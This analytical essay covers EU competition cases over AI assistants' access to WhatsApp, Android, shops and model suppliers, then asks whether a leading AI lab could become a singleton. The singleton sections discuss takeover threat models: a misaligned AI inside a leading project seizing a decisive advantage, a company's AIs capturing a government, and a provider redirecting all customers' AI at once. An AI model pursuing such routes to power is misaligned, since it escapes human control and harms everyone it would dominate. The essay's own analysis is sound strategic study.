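The Commission used ordinary antitrust law even though WhatsApp is also covered by the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's special law for large platforms. Steptoe offers the more convincing explanation, which is that the DMA contains a fixed list of duties and none of them quite fits. Its interoperability duty for messaging requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services, and an AI assistant isn't one. Antitrust law's general ban on abuse can cover conduct that legislators didn't foresee, but the Commission has to prove much more in each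 case. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* suggests that the need for speed may explain the choice, but the Commission can impose interim measures under the DMA too.

### Phones, shops and model suppliers

The DMA did apply to the dispute over Android, Google's operating system for phones. The Commission found that competing assistants had restricted access to important Android functions, which put them at a disadvantage to Google's Gemini. On 16 July 2026 it issued binding measures to give them equal access. According to Hausfeld, Google has until 1 August 2027 to implement most of the measures.

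That is more than a year, compared with five working days for WhatsApp. Ribera stressed that Meta only had to resume what it had been doing, with no new engineering. Google may have to build and test new connections. The developer offering the best model at a given price usually keeps that position for only a few months, so the assistants that benefit in August 2027 may not be the ones that needed help in 2026.

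Shops control a different connection, the one between AI agents and their sites. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon with the customer's own login. Amazon objected that the agent didn't identify itself, while Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's permissions. If Perplexity is right, a shop can't exclude agents without excluding the people they work for, but if Amazon is right, any seller, including United Airlines, can decide which agents its customers may use.

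Firms can also use access to their models against rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to the programming tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. SpaceX also develops AI models, so OpenAI had become a supplier to a direct rival.

OpenAI sells its own programming tool, Codex, and could gain some of Cursor's customers by cutting Cursor off. It might also have worried that SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, would train its own models on the answers of OpenAI's models (distillation), which would be a reason to end access even if Codex gained nothing. Cursor could still use Anthropic's models, open-weight models and SpaceX's models.

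Those alternatives would be less reassuring if several suppliers refused to serve Cursor. Anthropic also competes with it, through Claude Code. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused, Cursor would lose the models that hold most of the business market. Antitrust law is better at stopping a refusal by a single firm that controls access than separate refusals by several firms. Each refusal might be lawful on its own, because it would be hard to show that a supplier with, say, 27 per cent of the market was dominant.

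### When closing a connection shuts rivals out

Economists use the term foreclosure when a firm uses its control over something rivals need in order to shut them out. The cases differ in how scarce the connection is:

| Connection | Controlled by | Product that could gain | Rivals' other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's business interface | Meta | Meta AI | Their own apps and websites |
| Android's system functions | Google | Gemini | Ordinary apps that can do less, or other makers' phones |
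| Amazon's shop | Amazon | Amazon's own shopping assistant | Other shops |
| OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Codex | Other makers' models |

Every controller in the table has a product that could gain from closing the connection. This fits the argument by Crémer and colleagues that a large firm weakens its links to rivals when the advantage over them outweighs the lost business. But it doesn't prove a motive, because most large technology companies now have an AI product that could gain from such a closure, whatever the reason for it.

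The effect of shutting out a rival depends on where its users go. Suppose Meta bans two assistants from WhatsApp, each with a million users there. The first is famous, and 800,000 of its users install its own app. The second is a startup whose users mostly liked messaging it without installing anything, and only 100,000 install its app. If half of each assistant's remaining users switch to Meta AI, Meta gains 100,000 users from the famous assistant and 450,000 from the startup.

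ChatGPT resembles the first assistant. Its 50 million WhatsApp users are only about one-eighteenth of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI claimed in March 2026, although the figures come from different dates and may count people differently. OpenAI could probably withstand losing them, but the same ban could force a startup that Meta had hardly noticed to close.

Meta AI also has advantages that the order doesn't address. Turkey's competition authority found that it has its own icon in WhatsApp, which users can't remove, and that people can also reach it from the search bar or call it into a group chat. Users have to find a rival on the business interface themselves, as they would any other contact. Free access lets rivals into the app but doesn't make them as easy to use as Meta AI, whereas the Android measures aim at equal access to the system's functions.

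### The case against access mandates

Meta's most effective public objection is that OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" would get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (The Irish Times, 2026). The order does help OpenAI. If ten million Europeans started using assistants on WhatsApp and nine million of them chose ChatGPT, the order could make the market more concentrated.

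One reason is that Meta itself had chosen to let AI assistants connect for free. Large rivals also need the access least, so small ones gain more relative to their size. The Commission could have limited free access to small companies, but a startup that outgrew the size limit would then suddenly face the fee that the Commission considers unaffordable.

A fee based on cost would be fairer to Meta. If a reply costs Meta a tenth of a cent to carry, 100 replies cost 10 cents, and the startup in the earlier example would still keep 50 cents a month per user. If access were free, Meta would pay those 10 cents itself, or $5 million a month for 50 million users. But somebody would have to check Meta's costs, which could take months. Free access is a crude rule, but the Commission could enforce it within a week.

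The Commission rejected Meta's argument about technical pressures, and Meta's behaviour also weakens it. Meta had carried this traffic before the ban and offered to carry it again for a fee. A real cost would justify a charge to cover it, but it is hard to see why it would justify banning every rival while leaving Meta AI unrestricted.

Security is a more serious objection, especially for phones. An assistant on WhatsApp's business interface mainly sees what its users send it, but one that could read a phone's screen and operate other apps could do far more damage if an attacker tricked it. If each assistant independently had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw in a given year, going from one assistant to 20 would raise the chance that some users are exposed from 1 per cent to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

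However, a flaw in one of 20 equally popular assistants exposes only a twentieth of users, so the average number exposed is the same. The average would rise only if outside assistants were less safe than the platform's own. A regulator could let Google refuse any assistant that fails a published security test, provided that Gemini has to pass it too. Google knows its own system better than anyone else and could write a test that favored Gemini, so an independent body should have a say in the test.

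Mandates can also delay new products. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports that in June 2026 Apple blamed the DMA for the delay of its new AI version of Siri in the EU, and that the Commission rejected the accusation. Neither is a neutral source, since Apple dislikes the law and the Commission has an interest in defending it. But if a company has to open every new feature to competitors on the day it launches, some delay is plausible, and that would hurt customers.

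A rule that treats withdrawing access more strictly than never granting it could also discourage firms from opening up. Suppose a platform would earn $10 million from admitting outside agents, but sees a 20 per cent chance that it will later want to remove them. If being unable to remove them would then cost it $60 million, the expected cost is $12 million, so it keeps them out. United has never faced this risk because it can keep refusing access. Regulators could reduce the problem by letting platforms offer trial access with a fixed end date, although a platform might then make every offer a trial.

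The last objection is that intervention is premature. The International Center for Law & Economics doubts that AI markets will follow the path of earlier digital platforms, and changes in which firm leads in sales to businesses give that doubt some support. Ribera replies that authorities have waited too long before, and some markets were no longer open to challenge by the time they acted.

Both positions depend on the size of the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the ban would do lasting harm, H is the cost of that harm and C is the cost of an unnecessary order, the Commission should act when:

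p × H > (1 − p) × C

If the harm would cost $900 million and an unnecessary order would cost $100 million, acting makes sense when the probability of harm is above 10 per cent. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. The WhatsApp order is temporary and restores an arrangement that had already worked, so it would probably cost little if it proved unnecessary. It is therefore easier to defend than the Android measures, which require more of the platform and are harder to reverse.

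### What an access rule can change

An access rule can lower the cost of reaching users and stop a platform from choosing an assistant for its customers. It doesn't change training costs, so it is more likely to increase the number of companies that offer assistants than the number that develop leading models. Ribera mentioned that Europe has about 6,700 AI startups, but most of them presumably don't make general-purpose assistants and will gain nothing directly.

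The rule could also make rivals more dependent on the platform. A startup that puts all its effort into WhatsApp because access is free will have a serious problem if the order ends in 2029 and Meta brings back the fee. A safer plan would be to use WhatsApp to find customers and then give them a reason to install the startup's own app.

Messaging is an early example of a mandate to let rivals connect. In November 2025, Meta began letting WhatsApp users chat with people on other apps, and one of the first two services to connect was a small European app then called BirdyChat. Elbadil's *إطلاق ميزة المراسلة الجماعية المتوافقة مع واتساب في أوروبا* reports that nearly a third of the messages the app's users sent over six months went to people on WhatsApp. In December 2026, the app added group chats that work with WhatsApp.

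These figures come from the company, but they suggest that its users valued the connection. They don't show that the connection has weakened WhatsApp. More than 50,000 people joined the app's waiting list before it opened to the public in May 2026, while WhatsApp has three billion users. A mandate can work as intended for the people who use it without much changing the leader's position.

For AI assistants, the January 2026 cut-off created a useful natural experiment. Each company that had to leave WhatsApp could report how many of its users followed it elsewhere:

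share retained = WhatsApp users who moved to its own app or website / WhatsApp users before the ban

Meta was largely right that startups didn't need WhatsApp if they kept 80 per cent of their users, and the Commission was right if they kept 10 per cent. The figure for ChatGPT would be weak evidence either way, because nearly everyone who used it on WhatsApp already knew where else to find it. Companies that complained to the Commission have a reason to report low numbers, so an auditor should check their figures.

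It is harder to establish whether the order worked. A rise in the number of assistants on WhatsApp would show only that companies accepted free access. Better evidence would be that small assistants gained new users and kept them. Researchers could compare Europe with other countries, but not with Italy, Brazil or Turkey before June, because all three had intervened separately. (Turkey's order also required access to be economically viable, which guards against a prohibitive fee.) Meta's free month and its paused policy also make the starting date less clear.

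The most informative test may come when the order expires. If assistants that grew through WhatsApp can then pay a fee or leave without losing most of their users, three years of access will have given them a lasting position in the market. If they collapse, the order will only have postponed the effect of the ban.

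## Whether a market leader could become a singleton

Four things would have to happen for a leading AI provider to become a singleton. First, its systems would have to be more capable than anyone else's, which leading the market doesn't guarantee, because good distribution alone can win a large market share. Second, its lead would have to last or grow. Third, the company, or an AI it had built, would have to turn that lead into economic or military power. Fourth, rivals and governments would have to fail to stop it. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, but it shows why someone can expect one company to dominate AI and still doubt that it could rule the world.

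### Kokotajlo's argument

A soft takeoff is a rise in AI capability that takes years rather than days. People who expect one often think that no project could get far enough ahead to take over, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo (2019) disputes this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He starts from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he sees a 30 per cent or greater chance that a single project could take over the world if it chose to. He worries most that an AI with the wrong goals, inside the leading project, would make that choice.

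Kokotajlo estimates the necessary lead from military history. In chess, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guesses that, on the same scale, Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910, and he notes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. From such cases he concludes that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years.

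The comparison leaves out that Germany in 1939 also had tens of millions of people, an army and the factories to supply it, while an AI company 30 "years" ahead might have a few thousand employees and some data centres.

Kokotajlo has a better answer to the point about innovating faster than everyone else. Suppose the world publishes 90 discoveries a month, while the leading project makes another 10 and keeps them secret. The project makes only a tenth of the discoveries, but it can use all 100, while everyone else can use only 90. Leaks and spies would reduce this advantage, but he expects them to speed up much less than research does, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

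He imagines a future in which the leading AI companies become secretive and the one in front is a year ahead of the next. Leaks, spying and sales then cut its lead to six months. He equates this with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, which is Christiano's range, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster, so his conclusion depends on a speed in the upper half of that range.

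### Trade and size

Christiano replied that a project hoarding its technology would fall behind. Companies routinely pay to use one another's private technology, and a lab that sells its own can spend the money on chips, energy and more research. Kokotajlo agreed that hoarding fails in the long run, but thought investors or a rich parent company could support a lab for the few years it needed. DeepMind, for example, was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year in 2019.

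Their disagreement depends on how fast AI makes the rest of the economy grow. If two labs each start with $10 billion a year, and one doubles its budget annually by selling AI while the other keeps its advances secret and relies on a fixed grant, the first lab has $80 billion a year after three years. The advantage the second lab gets from its secrets would have to outweigh an eightfold difference in spending.

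In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, Dai suggested a way to avoid this choice. Like a search engine company, an AI company could sell its services to everyone, keep the underlying technology secret, and fund its research with the revenue. This is close to how the leading AI companies already work. The weakness is that a competitor can buy the answers and train on them, which is known as distillation.

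Christiano also objected to the idea that one project could win by having more computing power. If AI is about to transform the world, people will spend a large part of the world's income on computing. Suppose they spend $10 trillion a year. A project with more computing power than all the others combined would need over $5 trillion, which is more than the total budgets of all but a few governments. Such a project would already be on the scale of a coalition of states, rather than a company that might one day become powerful.

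Kokotajlo answered that he meant more computing power than any single competitor, which is a much easier condition to meet. Christiano thought that if size mattered so much, investors would already have pooled their money into something far larger, and that it would be a gigantic market failure if they hadn't. The two men were much closer on states than on companies, because Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily.

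### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead is more capable than its rival by this factor:

ratio = 2^(L/D)

A four-month lead makes a developer's AI twice as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. By this arithmetic, faster progress could make an ordinary lead dangerous even if the lead gets no longer.

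However, a project's lead in time doesn't usually stay the same when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong for this reason in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage). He compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind behind both cars provides 90 per cent of the acceleration, as public research might, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

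Suppose it takes 400 discoveries to double capability, the leader has 400 secret ones, and its rival gains 100 a month. The rival is four months behind, capability doubles every four months, and the leader is twice as capable as the rival. If research then becomes four times faster, the rival can make up the 400 discoveries in one month, but capability also doubles every month, so the leader is still twice as capable. To be 16 times as capable, the leader would need 1,600 secret discoveries.

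What matters, then, is how quickly the leader adds secrets and how long it can keep them. If it makes a share p of the world's discoveries and each one stays secret for m months, its secrets amount to p × m months of the world's research. The ratio becomes:

ratio = 2^(pm/D)

| Leader's share of discoveries | How long they stay secret | Ratio if capability doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every month |
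|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 24 months | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 6 months | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 24 months | 3.5 | 147 |

Kokotajlo still thinks a company that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. In this simplified model, that is plausible only if the company can also keep its secrets for a long time. If its secrets lasted six months, it would be 3.5 times as capable as its rivals even at the faster pace, a big but hardly irresistible advantage.

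In the model, the effect on m also depends on the kind of interoperability. Sharing learned content shortens m directly, and distillation does so without the leader's consent. A protocol for exchanging messages has little effect on m, because an agent can send a perfect answer without revealing how its maker trained it.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the top position and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

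Seven weeks understates how long a company stays ahead, because a company often beats its own record. In a later edition of the index, for which Epoch AI lists each record-setting model with its developer, only nine of the 17 changes at the top were from one company to another. A better measure of a lead is the time until a different company's model scores higher. Epoch's scores and release dates give these results for five of OpenAI's record-setting models:

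| OpenAI model | Released | First higher score from another company | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |

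The seven-month lead is partly an artifact of small scoring differences. In under three months, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3, well inside the margin of error. The shortest lead is equally doubtful, since Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point and an earlier edition of the index ranked them in the opposite order. A lead of three or four months is a fair summary.

Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had lagged by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in a study published in October 2025. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it was not significantly worse than the older closed model. If it must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about seven months.

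Newer figures for computer security are similar. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months in October 2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for security work in June 2026, was 4–7 months behind, compared with 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

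One country's lead over another also matters, because Christiano and Kokotajlo both take a state more seriously than a company as a potential singleton. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3 points, a score American models had passed about four and a half months earlier.

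If capability doubles every four months, a company four months ahead is twice as capable as its rival, and a country seven months ahead is 3.4 times as capable. Today's leads are about as long as the lower of Kokotajlo's two thresholds, 0.3 years, but that threshold assumes progress 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Short leads could grow if the best AI system also did the best AI research. The leader would then make a larger share of discoveries and the doubling time would fall, both of which would increase the ratio.

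The public scores show no sign of this yet. Epoch found that the frontier of its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). The slope is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. The new method made progress much faster, but the pace has stayed about the same since. If research fed strongly on itself, the line should bend upwards. The leads in the table haven't grown either, though they should have if owning the best model were a large advantage in building the next one.

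This is only moderate evidence. A one-point gain on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in research ability, so a straight line could hide a large change in what models can contribute. AI may also be speeding up research while the remaining problems get harder, and the two effects could cancel out for a while. And the scores mostly cover released models, whereas the feedback would start with the models companies use internally.

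Tests of particular skills give mixed results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, with little evidence that they learn from experience. This would limit them as researchers, because research depends on learning from failed experiments. But on another benchmark, models work alone for up to several weeks to rebuild real computer programs from scratch, and the best one scores 56 per cent. Much of AI research is programming of this kind, so a model could speed up a lab's work considerably even if it learned nothing from one attempt to the next.

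### Turning a lead into power

A more capable model doesn't automatically give its owner more power. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi says that if AI can do most jobs, a country's economic power will depend largely on how much AI it can run, much as it depends on labour today. The amount of computing power would then matter as much as the quality of the model.

Suppose one company has a share s of the world's computing power, its rivals have the rest, and a model that is twice as capable does twice as much useful work on the same chips. The company does more AI work than everyone else combined if:

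ratio > (1 − s)/s

A company with 20 per cent of the computing power needs a model four times as good, or a lead of eight months if capability doubles every four months. With 40 per cent, it needs a model only 1.5 times as good, or a lead of about ten weeks. Market concentration could therefore contribute to a singleton by giving the company more revenue to buy a larger share of the chips, which reduces the lead in quality it needs.

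The condition is probably too easy to meet, because a company could meet it and, like any monopolist, still be subject to governments. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that more than half of world output would be enough to win by brute military force. That is reasonable for a state that can turn its output into weapons, but a company would have to do so while a government could observe it.

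The military route that thezvi describes includes drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyberattacks. In an essay that *The Epoch Brief* summarises, Denain and Ho complain that people predicting futuristic technology often consider only how capable AI will become, and not how hard the technology is to build. If a new weapon needs a factory that takes 18 months to build, a company four months ahead may still finish first, but its rivals and its government would have 18 months to notice the construction.

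Cyberattacks are the fastest way to use a lead because they don't need a factory, but followers can launch them too. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received them. Epoch estimates that the model is 6–7 months behind the frontier. If opponents half a year behind could badly hurt a leader, the leader doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage unless its own AI can protect it.

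Kokotajlo later imagines a company gaining control of the US government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, all made more effective by technology. The company's own AIs would probably have taken it over already. Small groups have captured large states before, and this would need a much smaller lead than a war would. The obstacle is that other companies could lobby too, with AI only a few months worse.

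In Dai's search-engine model, the company could become a singleton by a separate route, redirecting all its customers' AI at once, as the controller of a shared low-level service could. Market share matters most here, because each additional customer brings one more organisation under the company's influence.

### Whether rivals and states would stop it

The followers' most obvious defence is to pool their research, which could let the second to tenth projects overtake the first. Kokotajlo doubts that they would, because the second to tenth most powerful countries could do the same to the most powerful one and usually don't. A coalition would also have trouble keeping secrets from the leader, which needs to find only one member willing to leak them. He expects two or three coalitions of almost equal strength instead. That would still make a singleton less likely, because such evenly matched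 coalitions would keep one another in check.

He also argues that a coalition that succeeded would be another project with a decisive strategic advantage. This is true by definition, but a coalition of ten companies in five countries would have many more people able to object to what it did than a single company would.

Governments can respond more forcefully than rivals, and Kokotajlo himself expects a company that grew too powerful by selling products to be taxed, copied or nationalised. But governments can be too slow. The European Commission took about eight months to order Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, even though it regarded the case as urgent. In eight months, capability that doubles every four months would quadruple, while capability that doubles every month would grow 256-fold. Competition law would be useless at the faster pace. A government could still send police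 to a data centre the same day, but only if it knew it had a reason to do so.

### Keeping the best model off the market

A company that does not sell its best model protects itself from distillation. It also avoids attention and most kinds of interoperability, since a protocol can connect a customer only to what the company offers.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Before any public release, it let partners in a programme called Project Glasswing use the model to find and fix bugs. The safety reason for waiting was that attackers could use the same skill to break into systems. AISI counts the model's advance in cyber abilities among the largest since it began testing.

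Mythos helped organisations make their software safer, even though the model itself didn't spread and competitors learned very little about how to build one like it. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Epoch treats this as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale, although the count doesn't show which flaws Mythos found.

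Epoch says that leading labs hold back models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag may therefore be too low. Its list includes Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, marked as unreleased and without a score. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies, and even a company that sincerely withholds a model for safety can keep using it while others cannot.

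If one company's best public model is two months ahead of its rival's, and its internal model is another four months ahead, it leads by six months, assuming the rival has no unreleased progress. But if the rival is also holding back four months of progress, the lead is only two months. We can therefore infer little about a lab's lead from an impressive unreleased model unless we also know something about other labs' unreleased models.

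A lab that withholds a model loses revenue, and the share it loses depends on how long its lead will last. Suppose a new model earns an extra $1 billion a month until another company matches it. Waiting two months would give up $2 billion of the $3.5 billion the lab could earn from a lead of three and a half months, but only $2 billion of the $24 billion it could earn from a two-year lead. Close competition therefore puts strong pressure on labs to sell their best models, while a lab that was far ahead could more easily afford to wait.

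A leader can also sell a weaker model and keep its best one private. If it is six months ahead of its rivals, it can release a model that is one month ahead, earn most of the available premium, and use the better model for its own research. Published scores of released models wouldn't show the gap between the two.

### Signs that a lead is widening or closing

Regular measurements of a few quantities would give some warning:

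| What to measure | Widening lead | Closing lead |
|---|---|---|
| Time until another company matches the best model | Rises over several generations, for example from 3 months to 8 | Stays at a few months or falls |
| Time until outsiders reproduce a secret method | Gets longer | Gets shorter |
| Leader's internal model compared with its rivals' internal models | The gap grows | The gap shrinks |
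| Leader's share of computing power | Rises towards half | Falls |

A lead measured in months could be misleading unless the speed of progress is also tracked. If the lead fell from four months to three while the time capabilities take to double fell from four months to one and a half, the leader would go from twice as capable as its rival to four times as capable.

Private tests would be more reliable than public ones, since open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks their developers can't see, according to Epoch. Comparing internal models is the most important measurement and the hardest to make. Each leading company would have to let the same outside evaluators test its best model when training finished, whether or not the company planned to sell it. The evaluators would need to publish at least the size of the gap between the models.
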